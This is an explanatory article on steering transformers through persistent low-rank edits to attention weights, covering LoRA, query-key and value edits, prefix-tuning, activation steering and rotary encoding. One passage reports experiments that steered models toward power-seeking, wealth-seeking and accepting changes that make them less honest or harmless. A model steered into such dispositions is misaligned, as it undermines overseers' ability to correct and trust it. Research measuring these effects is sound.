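# Persistent low-rank edits to attention as a way of steering transformers

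## What is a persistent low-rank edit to attention?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The last layer's output vectors give the probabilities for the next token. Attention layers move information between token positions. How they do this depends on weights, which are large matrices of numbers set during training.

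A persistent low-rank edit adds a small correction to some of a transformer's attention weight matrices. The correction is low-rank because it acts along only a few directions of the vectors that pass through each matrix. It is persistent because it applies to every token of every input until someone removes it. Researchers use such edits to change a model's tone, its language or how often it refuses a request, without adding an instruction to each prompt.

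### One attention head, step by step

Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's original embedding and the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the residual stream. Each head works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while a large model's residual stream can have tens of thousands.

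The residual stream at position i, after the usual normalisation, is a row of d numbers, x_i. The head has dimension d' and its own matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which it uses as follows.

1. Three matrices turn each position's vector into a query q_i = x_i W_Q, a key k_i = x_i W_K and a value v_i = x_i W_V, each with d' entries.
2. For the current position i and each available position j, the head computes an attention logit, s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d'. A high logit means that the query and the key point in similar directions.
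3. The softmax function turns the logits into attention weights, a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im), which are positive and sum to one.
4. The head averages the values with these weights, r_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, multiplies the result by the output matrix, and adds r_i W_O to the residual stream at position i.

This is the scaled dot-product attention from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. Dividing by √d' keeps the logits from growing with the size of the head. Without it, large heads would put nearly all the weight on a single token. If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so their attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

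The query and key matrices enter only into the weights a_ij. The value and output matrices enter only into what the head moves once those weights are settled. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are completely separable, and the separation gives two kinds of edit. A query-key edit changes where a head attends, and a value-output edit changes what it writes to the residual stream. (In many current models several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so an edit to a shared matrix reaches the whole group.)

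A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The keys and values of earlier tokens therefore stay the same as the text grows, so software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. According to *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025), this reduces the computation for attention at step t from the order of t²d' operations to the order of td'. The stored keys and values depend on W_K and W_V, and on everything in the earlier layers that shaped x, so an existing cache no longer matches the model if these weights change.

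### Rank, and the form of the edit

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can point. The simplest case is a column multiplied by a row:

```
[1]               [2  0  1]
[2] · [2  0  1] = [4  0  2]
[3]               [6  0  3]
```

The matrix on the right has nine entries but rank one, since each of its rows is a multiple of (2, 0, 1). For the input (1, 1, 0), the dot product with the column is 1·1 + 1·2 + 0·3 = 3, so the output is three times the row, or (6, 0, 3). For the input (1, 1, −1), the dot product is 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, so the output is zero. The column therefore determines how strongly, and with which sign, an input triggers the matrix, and the row determines the direction of the output. A sum of r such column-times-row products has rank at most r.

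A low-rank edit replaces a weight matrix W with

W' = W + λAB,

where A has r columns, B has r rows, r is far smaller than the dimensions of W, and λ sets the strength. An input x then produces xW + λ(xA)B: the original output, plus a term that first squeezes x into r numbers and then spreads them along r fixed directions. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, apply edits of this form to all four attention matrices in every layer. They point out that the direct change at each matrix stays within a subspace of at most r dimensions, whatever the input.

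The most common way to find A and B is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA* as an alternative to retraining a whole model that takes fewer computing resources. They hypothesized that the change in weights a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank" even where the weights themselves do not. They freeze the original matrix and train only the two thin ones. One starts with random entries and the other with zeros, so their product is zero and training begins from the unmodified model. A constant divided by r scales the product and serves as λ. (They write vectors as columns, so the edit appears in their paper as W₀ + BA.) A LoRA adapter is thus a low-rank edit found by training, but the two factors can also be calculated directly from a model's activations.

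### What makes the edit persistent

An operator can run the model with A and B in two ways. The first is to merge the edit by computing W + λAB once and storing the result in place of W. The edited model then has exactly as many weights as before and runs at the same speed. Subtracting λAB restores the original weights, as Hu and colleagues note, and adding a different product then switches the model to another task. The second way is to keep A and B in a separate file and add their contribution during each computation. This is slightly slower but lets one copy of the base model serve many adapters. *ForkKV* (2026), a design for serving many LoRA adapters at once, takes advantage of this separation. In a typical case, the cached product xW has 1,024 numbers per token, while xA has only 16.

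In exact arithmetic, the two arrangements define the same function, and the edit is persistent in both. The same parameters act on every token of a conversation, whether the user or the model wrote it, and the edit doesn't need a trigger or a reminder to stay in effect.

If someone switches an adapter on halfway through a conversation, the keys and values already in the KV cache come from the unedited model, and the adapted model cannot use them. It has to process the whole conversation again through all the layers, because a change in one attention layer alters the input to every later one. Serving software therefore has to keep the two models' cache entries separate. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, labels each cached block with a hash of its tokens and those before it. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025)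 explains that for ordinary adapters, vLLM also includes the adapter's identity in the hash.

Activated LoRA, the method of Greenewald and colleagues, avoids the recomputation by giving up part of the persistence. Its edited matrices act only on the tokens of a short invocation sequence and all later tokens, so earlier tokens keep the base model's keys and values. When such an adapter checks an answer that the base model has just written, it runs up to 35 times faster than an ordinary adapter, but it sometimes needs a higher rank to do equally well. Greenewald and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that an ordinary adapter can also change the keys and values of the earlier tokens, and so can store useful information in them for later queries to use. If so, a persistent edit can work at low rank partly because it acts on every token.

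The word "persistent" has other uses in this literature. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, call adapters "non-persistent" because an operator can detach them, whereas Jafari and colleagues describe adapters as modules that persist across inputs. Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs*, uses the word for a bank of vectors that accumulates new information from one session to the next. A LoRA adapter would not count as persistent memory in that sense, because it stays static after training.

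### Four ways to influence attention

A weight edit has three main rivals, and they differ in what somebody has to supply while the model runs.

| Method | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | The tokens in the context | Room in the context, and the same text again in each new conversation |
| Stored key-value entries | The entries a head can attend to | Control over the KV cache, and training if the entries are learned |
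| A vector added at run time | The residual stream at chosen layers | Code that intervenes each time the model runs |
| A weight edit | The matrices themselves | Access to the weights, and a training run or calculation beforehand |

An instruction at the start of a prompt affects later tokens only through its keys and values, so it acts much like stored entries. Prefix-tuning, introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), trains artificial keys and values and places them before the real text at every layer. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that every learned prompt has an equivalent prefix. If tokens can attend only backwards and the positions line up, a model with prompt vectors in front of the text gives the same results on that text as a model with the corresponding prefix. The converse is false, because a trained prefix can contain keys and values that no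 prompt would produce. This extra freedom has limits in practice, since performance in the original experiments rose with prefix length only up to about 200 entries for summarisation and about 10 for turning tables into text, then dropped slightly.

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* proves that extra entries of either kind cannot change the relative attention within the content, and can only push an attention layer's output in a fixed direction. In the three-token example, a stored entry with a logit of 2 adds 7.4 to the denominator, which lowers the weights on the three tokens from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. Each weight falls by the same 40 per cent, so the first token still gets 2.7 times the weight of the second. A query-key edit does not have this limit, because it changes the logits of the content tokens themselves. If it raised the third logit from 0 to 2,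 the third token would get the same weight as the first.

The restriction applies to a single layer with unchanged inputs. In a deep model, the prefix's effect on one layer's output alters the residual stream that feeds the next layer, which changes the queries and keys of the content tokens there. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports experiments in which prefix-tuning changed attention patterns significantly, and more so with longer prefixes, but still performed badly. So the proof shows a real difference in mechanism, but it probably does not by itself explain prefix-tuning's weak results.

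Stored entries need no training if they come from ordinary text. *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) runs a reminder through the unmodified model, saves the resulting keys and values, and attaches them at a few selected layers (5 of 48 in one model). The reminder never appears in the transcript. In one experiment, the desired style changed partway through a conversation with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The stored reminder brought the replies closer to the new style than a visible prompt did (alignment score 0.82 against 0.44), but the judged quality of the replies fell from 8.5 to 7.8.

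The third method, activation steering, changes the model's internal activations while it runs. Ostermann and colleagues describe its simplest form in three steps: choose a concept, compute a steering vector v for it, and add that vector at chosen layers during generation, so that the activation x becomes x + αv for some strength α. One way to get v is to run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other. A more robust version averages the difference over many pairs of examples. The weights stay the same, and removing the vector takes effect at once. But someone has to pick the layers and the strength, and the serving software has to add the vector every time it runs the model. A merged weight edit needs no extra step at run time, because the ordinary forward computation already includes it.

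### The boundary with prompt highlighting

Some methods use much the same algebra as a query-key edit but aren't persistent. In prompt highlighting, a user marks part of the prompt, and the method increases the attention that the marked tokens receive. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, SEKA, which in outline replaces the key k of each marked token with k + gPk. Here g sets the strength, and P is a projection matrix, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace and discards the rest.

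SEKA computes the projections in advance from synthetic prompts. Each passage appears once alone, once with a relevant question and once with an irrelevant one. A singular value decomposition, which ranks the directions in a matrix by size, then identifies the directions in the keys associated with relevance. SEKA edits only the attention heads whose keys shift enough between the two questions.

Ignoring positional encoding and key normalisation, applying this rule to every token would be the same as adding a fixed matrix, g·W_K P in the row notation used above, to the key matrix, which would be a persistent query-key edit. SEKA instead applies the rule only to tokens the user marks, and the experiments suggest that much of its effect comes from this marking. One test, CounterFact, gives the model a new fact that conflicts with what it learned in training. With Qwen3-4B, SEKA raised the share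 of answers following the new fact from 45 per cent to 99 per cent. Replacing the learned projections with random ones on the same selected heads still gave 95 per cent, but only 63 per cent with Gemma3-12B, so the learned directions clearly matter in some models. In another test, the answer was in one of thirty passages, and models usually do worst when it is in a middle one. Highlighting roughly the fifth to the twenty-fifth passage reversed this pattern, but highlighting all thirty made it slightly worse, which is a reason not to expect a persistent version of the edit to have the same effect.

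*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the edit to the values of the marked tokens, which changes what the head moves as well as where it attends. When Qwen3-4B predicted people's occupations from biographies, editing only the keys raised accuracy from 79.8 per cent to 92.4 per cent, while editing only the values raised it to 82.4 per cent. The term "low-rank" covers a wide range of ranks. The projection for one head shown in the paper keeps 89 of 128 dimensions, whereas LoRA adapters often have ranks of 16 or less.

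### Fixed parameters, varying effect

The edit's matrices are fixed, but its contribution, λ(xA)B, depends on the input x. The rank-one matrix above moved one input by (6, 0, 3) and left another unchanged. A plain steering vector, by contrast, shifts every x by the same amount, αv, at the point where it is added.

Because of the softmax, the effect of a query-key edit also depends on the other tokens in the context. Raising a token's logit from 0 to 2 lifts its weight from 0.09 to 0.42 when the only other tokens have logits of 2 and 1. If the larger of those two logits is 12 instead, the same rise leaves the weight below 0.0001. The changed output then goes into the residual stream and alters the inputs of later layers, which may have edits of their own. Jafari and colleagues use derivatives to make the general point that the shift in each logit varies with both token vectors involved, and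 that the change in the layer's output is generally a nonlinear function of its input.

MetaSteer relies on its edit having different effects on different inputs. It trains one set of parameters per model on examples from many concepts, freezes it, and uses it for concepts that were not in the training data. In one test, the same parameters were used to make a model act angry, disgusted, afraid, happy or sad in simple bargaining games. With MetaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B earned 20 of 30 points for changing its offers and responses in the direction that human players do, compared with 14 for an existing method. Since the parameters were identical for all five emotions, the input had to specify which emotion to act out. An edit trained for a single behaviour needs no such cue, but its strength will also vary between prompts.

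## How does an edit to queries and keys change where a model attends?

A query-key edit can change a head's attention weights only through the logits, and the change in each logit has an exact formula. Suppose the edit adds a low-rank matrix ΔW_Q to a head's query matrix and another, ΔW_K, to its key matrix. When the token at position i reads the token at position j, the query changes by Δq_i = x_i ΔW_Q and the key by Δk_j = x_j ΔW_K. Multiplying out the new dot product gives the old logit plus three cross terms:

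s'_ij = s_ij + (Δq_i · k_j + q_i · Δk_j + Δq_i · Δk_j) / √d'

Editing only the query matrix adds Δq_i · k_j to the query-key dot product, and editing only the key matrix adds q_i · Δk_j. Editing both adds these two terms and the product of the changes, Δq_i · Δk_j. Doubling the strength λ of both edits doubles the first two terms and quadruples the third.

Jafari and colleagues, whose MetaSteer edits both matrices, collapse the three terms into one expression, x_i M x_jᵀ / √d', where M is a fixed matrix built from the original weights and the edits. If each edit has rank r, M has rank at most 2r. This follows from writing it as

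M = ΔW_Q (W_K + ΔW_K)ᵀ + W_Q ΔW_Kᵀ,

since neither product can exceed rank r. So in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, a pair of rank-8 edits responds to at most 16 directions in the reading token and at most 16 in the token it reads. Nothing else about the two tokens affects the change.

### A gate and a match

The formula is easiest to read at rank one. Let the query edit be ΔW_Q = u pᵀ, where u is a column of d numbers and p has d' entries, and leave the keys alone. Then Δq_i = (x_i · u) p, and the logit changes by

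(x_i · u)(p · k_j) / √d'.

The factor x_i · u depends only on the reading token and acts as a gate. The factor p · k_j depends only on the token being read and measures how well that token's key matches p. The edit changes the logit only if both factors are non-zero.

Suppose three tokens again have logits 2, 1 and 0, in a head with d' = 4, so √d' = 2. If the first two keys have no component along p and p · k_3 = 4, the edit adds twice the gate's value to the third logit.

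| Gate x_i · u | Logits after the edit | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 0.422, 0.155, 0.422 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 4 | 0.114, 0.042, 0.844 |
| −1 | 2, 1, −2 | 0.721, 0.265, 0.013 |

A closed gate leaves the head unchanged. When the gate is open, the size and direction of the effect depend on x_i · u, which can take any value. A reading token with a negative component along u attends less to the matching token. The weights on the first two tokens keep their ratio of 2.7 to 1 in every row because the edit changes both logits by the same amount. In general, the edit multiplies the ratio between the weights on two tokens by the exponential of the difference between their logit changes.

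A key edit of the form ΔW_K = u pᵀ changes the logit by (q_i · p)(x_j · u) / √d', so u now picks out a feature of the token being read. In both query and key edits, u can be any direction in the residual stream, but p has to work through what the head already computes. A query edit can therefore respond to any feature of the reading token, but it can only match features that the head's keys already encode. A key edit can respond to any feature of the token being read, but it can only match features that the head's queries already encode. To connect two arbitrary features, a designer has to edit both matrices and rely on the product term, which at rank one is (x_i · u_Q)(p_Q · p_K)(x_j · u_K) / √d'. The logit change also includes a term from each edit alone, but these terms stay small if p_Q and p_K lie along directions that the head's existing queries and keys hardly use.

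*Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) studies the case where the gate is equally open for every query. Each head computes one extra number from each token's input and adds it to that token's logit for all queries. Through the softmax, this multiplies the token's contribution by the exponential of that number, whatever the query. In training, the numbers came to approximate each token's average logit across queries, more closely in deeper layers. This suggests that a head favours certain tokens partly independently of the query, and an edit without a selective gate can adjust only this part of its behaviour.

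The original query and key matrices are also sums of rank-one pieces, so an edit can remove or rescale a piece that is already there. A matrix can be split in many ways, most of them meaningless. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use the model's activations to narrow the choice. They train a sparse code in which each entry stands for one feature of the activations and also switches one rank-one component of the weight matrix on or off. Each matrix gets about 25,000 to 37,000 components, of which 32 are active on an average token. Deleting a component is a rank-one edit whose two directions come from the model itself.

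Query and key components need separate treatment because they meet only in the dot product of a particular head, whereas elsewhere in the network one component writes a direction that a later one reads. Cao and colleagues therefore score query-key pairs head by head. They tested this on a known circuit that completes sentences in which two people appear and one is named again, where the right continuation is the other person's name. Without any labels for the circuit, the method recovered components that detect the repeated name and components that steer attention away from it. This circuit is the main evidence for editing queries and keys in this way, since the interpretability scores come from two feed-forward matrices and one attention output matrix.

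### Constants added to keys and queries

Adding the same vector c to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged. Each logit for the reading token i rises by q_i · c / √d', which doesn't depend on the token j being read. This multiplies the softmax numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(q_i · c / √d'), so the factor cancels. In the example, logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Adding c to every query instead raises the logit for token j by c · k_j / √d', which differs between tokens and so doesn't cancel.

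The same asymmetry appears in the bias terms, the constant vectors that some transformers add to their queries, keys and values. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) expands the logit and finds that the query bias adds a term that depends only on the content of the keys, while the key bias can be dropped without consequence. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) proves that the key bias is redundant and confirms it in experiments on language modelling, understanding and generation. A low-rank key edit can therefore change where a head attends only through the differences it creates between tokens, since any part of the change that all the keys share has no effect on attention.

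In *DISCO*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) build a form of activation steering on this result. For each head, they compute a steering vector q, the average query on examples with a behaviour minus the average on examples without it, and add αq to every query. They prove that this multiplies the ratio of the attention weight on token i to that on token j by exp(α q · (k_i − k_j) / √d'). They steer the values in the same way, using a vector v. Because attention weights sum to one, adding αv to every value adds exactly αv to the head's output. They don't steer the keys, because they prove that adding the same vector to every key has no effect.

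Their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B give some idea of when it helps to change where a model attends. One test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When the prompt contained both a true and a false answer, steering the queries raised Llama's accuracy from 72.0 to 84.4 per cent, while steering the values raised it to 79.0. When Llama had to write its own answers, value steering worked better, raising the share that were both true and informative from 46.1 to 83.1 per cent, compared with 65.8 for query steering. Torop and colleagues hypothesise that query steering suits the multiple-choice prompt because attention can shift from one answer to the other. This fits the formula, since a head can attend only to text already in the context.

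The other tests measured whether steering could make the models more or less inclined to seek power, to seek wealth, or to accept changes that would make them less helpful, honest or harmless. A language model scored the replies from 1 to 4. Query steering alone gave uneven results. It raised Gemma's power-seeking score from 1.62 to only 1.73, while value steering raised it to 2.57. Combining the two worked better, and some version of the method came first in 13 of the 16 comparisons. The largest gain over the runner-up was 19.1 per cent.

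That runner-up adds a fixed vector to the input of the attention layer, which shifts queries, keys and values together. The shift in the keys cancels, so the method is equivalent to steering queries and values with one shared strength. Torop and colleagues measured how far they could raise each strength before more than 3 per cent of replies became incoherent or ungrammatical. (For TruthfulQA they used the best-scoring strength instead.) The limit for queries was three to eight times the limit for values. A shared strength therefore has to stay within the limit for values, well below what would work for queries. An edit that treats the query and value matrices separately avoids this problem.

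*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) shows that adding a constant vector to the queries leaves attention unchanged if and only if the vector is orthogonal to every difference between the keys in the context. Steering vectors generally fail this condition, and in the paper's experiments they often rerouted attention away from the tokens that a task depended on.

### Rotary encoding and shared keys

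Key constants generally do not cancel in models that use rotary position encoding, which matters for weight edits. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use this scheme, which rotates each query and key through angles proportional to its position. The rotations combine in the dot product, so the logit becomes q_i R_{i−j} k_jᵀ / √d', where R_{i−j} is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens.

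If someone adds c to the keys after the rotation, it still cancels by the argument above. If c enters before the rotation, the logit gains q_i R_{i−j} cᵀ / √d', which varies with distance. Suppose q_i and c both equal (2, 0) in one pair of dimensions that turns by 60 degrees per position, and are zero elsewhere, with √d' = 2 as before. The constant then adds 2 to the current token's logit, 1 to the previous token's, and −1 to the logit of the token two positions back. Three tokens that would otherwise have had equal weights get 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so c shifts attention toward recent tokens even though it contains no information about the text.

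Torop and colleagues leave rotary encoding out of their derivation and state that their arguments extend to it "with minor modifications". For the keys, the constant would have to be added after the rotation. The same condition applies to the claim in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) that key biases are irrelevant in any softmax head. Code that steers activations can intervene before or after the rotation, but a bias or weight edit always acts before it, because the model multiplies by the key matrix first and then rotates the result.

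Query edits also become sensitive to distance, because the match p · k_j in the rank-one formula becomes p R_{i−j} k_jᵀ. If p and the key are aligned in the pair of dimensions above, a match of 4 at distance zero falls to 2 one token back and to −2 two tokens back, where the edit reduces attention instead of increasing it. Real heads rotate different pairs of dimensions at very different speeds, and the slowest pairs barely rotate across hundreds of tokens. An edit meant to direct attention to a word anywhere in a long text therefore needs most of p to be in the slow dimensions.

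In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix (four in Llama 3.1 8B), and a key edit affects each head through its own queries, as Jafari and colleagues point out. A rank-one edit changes head h's logit by (q_i · p)(x_j · u) / √d', where q_i is that head's own query, so an edit meant for one head leaves the other three unchanged only if their queries have no component along p. *Multi-Head Attention* gives some reason to doubt that this condition holds. It found that the query-key product of a single head is not low-rank, but the product for all the heads in a layer together is, which suggests that heads reuse many of the same directions.

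A query edit can be confined to one head, because each head has its own block of columns in the query matrix. By default, an ordinary LoRA adapter acts on the whole matrix before the model divides the result into heads, so at rank one all the heads in the layer share the gate u, and only the vector p differs between them.

### What a prepended entry cannot do

A query-key edit can change the ratios of attention within a prompt, while text or learned entries in front of it cannot. The proof in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* also shows where such entries can move a head's output. If a prefix adds one entry with value v_0, the weight on each content token becomes

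a'_ij = a_ij (1 − a'_i0),

where a'_i0 is the share of attention that the new entry takes. The head's output becomes a'_i0 v_0 + (1 − a'_i0) r_i, which lies on the straight line between the old output r_i and the fixed vector v_0. The content decides how far along this line the output moves but has no influence on where the line leads. A longer prefix offers more vectors to move towards. In the trained prefixes that the paper examined, though, attention was split among the entries in nearly the same proportions whatever the input, so most of this extra room went unused.

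In a small experiment, researchers trained a one-head transformer to sort numbers in ascending order, and its head learned to attend to the smallest numbers first. Full fine-tuning retrained the model to sort in descending order, since it could make the head attend to the largest numbers first. With prefix-tuning instead, the head kept attending to the zeros, and the output began with zeros, ended in a run of threes and was not sorted in either direction. Prefix-tuning's small number of trainable parameters does not fully explain this failure, because the researchers also report that fine-tuning equally few weights can be enough to learn a new task.

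Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a related conclusion without analyzing the attention layer. They treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor that starts with the range of tasks in its training data and narrows that range as it reads. A prompt can only supply evidence, and for some target tasks no evidence leads to the right predictions, so the weights have to change.

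*PrefixMemory-Tuning* notes that a prefix has little influence when the input is long relative to it. The stored entry with a logit of 2, which received 40 per cent of the attention beside the three example tokens, receives 0.7 per cent beside a hundred copies of each. A query edit that raises a matching token's logit by 2 multiplies its attention relative to any non-matching token by 7.4 at either length, although its share of the total still falls as the context grows.

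A prefix also cannot be switched off completely, as a gated edit can by closing its gate. Every query gives the prefix's entry some attention, because exponentials are never zero. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* describes a similar difference geometrically: LoRA's possible settings include the original model, whereas prefix-tuning follows a curve that does not pass through it.

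### Folding a prompt token into an existing one

A prompt token and a changed activation affect attention differently, but they can lead to the same output. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove that, for a single head and a single reading token, changing the vector of the last input token can produce the same output as adding a prompt token after it. This holds if there is some vector z that the value matrix maps to zero and whose key has a non-zero dot product with the reading token's query. The first condition is easy to meet, because the value matrix maps thousands of dimensions to about a hundred and so must discard most directions.

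For example, if the last input token has logit 2 and a prompt token has logit 1, their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, which add 10.11 to the denominator. A single token can replace both if its value is 0.73 times the input token's value plus 0.27 times the prompt token's, and its logit is the logarithm of 10.11, or 2.31. Mixing the two tokens' vectors in the same proportions gives the right value but a logit of only 1.73. Adding a suitable multiple of z raises the logit by the missing 0.58 without changing the value.

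The outputs now match even though the attention patterns differ. A real prompt token would have preserved the ratios among the input tokens' attention weights, but here the altered token has gained weight relative to the other input tokens. Different attention patterns can therefore produce the same head output, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a changed pattern as evidence of changed behaviour.

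The match is exact for one reading token. Zhu and Zhu show that the same displacement also works for any query that differs from the original only in directions orthogonal to two particular key vectors. In a head with 128 dimensions, the query can therefore vary freely in at least 126. Outside this set of queries, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Replacing several prompt tokens, or changing several input tokens at once, adds constraints and shrinks the set. Measurements in real models were consistent with this, as errors were larger further from the set and generally larger with more tokens.

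The proof holds every other vector in the layer fixed, and Zhu and Zhu do not claim that a whole model would behave identically. It motivates their experiment, in which they steer only a short span starting at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, this brief intervention, sometimes on a single token, often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to general ability. It also worked on tasks where the desired format applied only to the final answer, after some reasoning. The altered token stays in the KV cache, where later tokens continue to attend to it, and the text it helps to produce also becomes part of the context. The theorem offers weaker support for a fixed weight edit, because the displacement depends on the particular prompt token, input token and query. An edit could reproduce that displacement only where its contribution λ(xA)B happened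 to be close to the right vector.

### Installing a behaviour in attention

The experiments so far start from behaviour a model already shows to some degree. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) instead tried to write new behaviour into a model without training. His model had the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and learned position embeddings rather than rotary ones. He tried to add an association of the form "after token A, predict token B" between two randomly chosen tokens. He wrote it into one spare component at a time and compared two places for it.

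One was a feed-forward unit. Feed-forward layers follow the attention layers and process each position separately, and each of their units detects one direction and writes another. The other was a channel of an attention head, which is one of the d' dimensions of the head's value vectors together with the matching row of the output matrix. Writing to a channel is a very small value-output edit that does not change the attention pattern.

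| Place of the edit | Strength needed | Rank of B where A occurs | Rank of B elsewhere | Held-out loss (unedited: 3.173) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward unit | 1 | 578 → 1 | 778 → 782 | 3.181 |
| Attention channel | 8 | 108 → 1 | 826 → 1142 | 3.501 |

Both edits made B the model's first choice after A, but the attention edit needed eight times the strength of the feed-forward edit and raised the loss on ordinary text by a tenth. Oskin counted an attempt as successful if B entered the top ten after A, B did not rise elsewhere, and the loss increased by less than 10 per cent. By this measure, 32 per cent of the feed-forward edits and 10 per cent of the attention edits succeeded.

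Oskin attributes the difference to averaging. A feed-forward unit's output depends only on the current position, while an attention channel outputs a weighted average of values from all the positions the head attends to. The installed channel gathered 0.38 where A was the current token and −0.06 where A was absent. This contrast was about a third of what a feed-forward unit provided. Similarly, in the three-token example, a value edit that adds a vector e to the third token's value changes the head's output by only 0.09e, because that token gets 9 per cent of the attention. Increasing the edit's strength compensates for this but also magnifies its effects at every other position.

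The choice of head mattered. In some heads, what arrived was almost uncorrelated with the value at the current position (−0.02), while in others the correlation reached 0.75. In another set of trials, Oskin moved the edit from the quietest channel in a layer to the head that picked up A most sharply. The signal rose from 0.30 to 1.53, and B climbed from rank 574 to rank 14. But the share of edits that took hold and stayed local rose only from 1 per cent to 8 per cent, so finding a better head does not solve the problem.

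The edit worked once it also changed the queries and keys so that the head attends to the token that carries the information. Oskin adds a term to the logit equal to a strength κ times the product of two dot products, one for each token in the pair. This term has the gate-and-match form of the rank-one edit. In the three-token example, raising the third logit by 2 lets 0.42e through instead of 0.09e, with no change to the value edit.

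The right size for κ depends on the head, because logits differ in scale between heads by orders of magnitude. A κ far too weak to move one head saturates another. Oskin therefore sets κ in multiples of the standard deviation of the head's logits. Within a certain range of these multiples, the new term combines with the head's existing attention pattern. The existing logits tended to favour nearby tokens, so the edited heads attended to recent occurrences of the chosen token.

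Oskin used this to build a circuit across two layers. A head marks positions according to whether a chosen token has occurred, and a feed-forward unit two layers later detects the mark and promotes a target word. In one case, a head in layer 8 responded to "did" and a unit in layer 10 promoted "good", which rose from rank 920 to rank 3 where the head fired and fell from 1,751 to 1,816 elsewhere. Over 24 combinations of tokens, the target's median rank was 29 where the condition token had occurred earlier in the text and 4,970 where it had not. For 96 per cent of the combinations, at least one setting brought the target into the top ten, but only 54 per cent had a setting that did so within the 10 per cent limit on loss.

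The limiting factor in these circuits was the estimate of the mark that the feed-forward unit has to recognise, not the attention edit. Two layers add their own contributions to the residual stream before the mark reaches that unit, so Oskin estimates the mark's form on arrival by comparing positions with and without it. When the estimate used two positions, the target ranked about 5 times higher where the head fired than elsewhere. With the full sample, it ranked about 72 times higher, and the ratio was still rising as positions were added.

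## When is a low-rank edit the same as adding a steering vector?

A low-rank edit adds λ(xA)B, while a steering vector adds a constant shift, αv. The two can match only when λ(xA)B has the same direction and size for every token. A rank-one edit to a matrix that writes directly into the residual stream adds a vector with a fixed direction, so only its size can depend on the input.

### A fixed direction with a varying size

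Take a single head and the rank-one value edit ΔW_V = u pᵀ. Each value gains (x_j · u) pᵀ. The attention weights stay as they were, and the head's contribution to the residual stream at position i changes by

[Σ_j a_ij (x_j · u)] pᵀ W_O.

The row pᵀ W_O is the same for every input. The bracket is a single number, the attention-weighted average of x_j · u over the tokens being read. An output edit ΔW_O = s eᵀ, where s has d' entries and e has d, changes the contribution by (r_i · s) eᵀ, also a number times a fixed row.

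In the three-token example, if x_j · u is 1 for the third token and 0 for the others, the value edit adds 0.09 times the fixed row. If only the first token has the feature, it adds 0.67 times the row. If all three have it, the edit adds exactly the row, however the head divides its attention.

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves the fixed-direction result for linear attention, a simplified form that uses the query-key dot products without a softmax. The result holds for any data distribution. The derivation above gives the same result with a softmax, because it requires only that a value or output edit does not change the attention weights.

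An ordinary rank-one adapter on the value matrix covers all the heads in a layer. Each head averages x_j · u with its own attention weights and then writes through its own part of the output matrix, so with 32 heads, the layer's total shift can vary along as many as 32 fixed directions. A rank-one adapter on the whole output matrix always writes along e, because it acts after the heads' results are combined.

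Query and key edits do not shift a head's output in a fixed direction. In linear attention, a rank-one query edit changes the head's contribution by (x_i · u) Σ_j (p · k_j) v_j W_O. This is a mixture of the values already in the context, so the direction changes with the text. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* concludes that such an edit resembles a steering vector only to the extent that these mixtures are similar across the input distribution. In its experiments, value and output updates produced activation shifts of exactly rank one. Query and key updates produced more scattered shifts and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour.

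When training could change all the attention matrices, the query-key part contributed meaningfully, and the combined effect was not the sum of the parts. This is because, in the formula, a query-key edit changes the weights a_ij, which multiply whatever the value edit has written at each token. The associations Oskin installed relied on this interaction.

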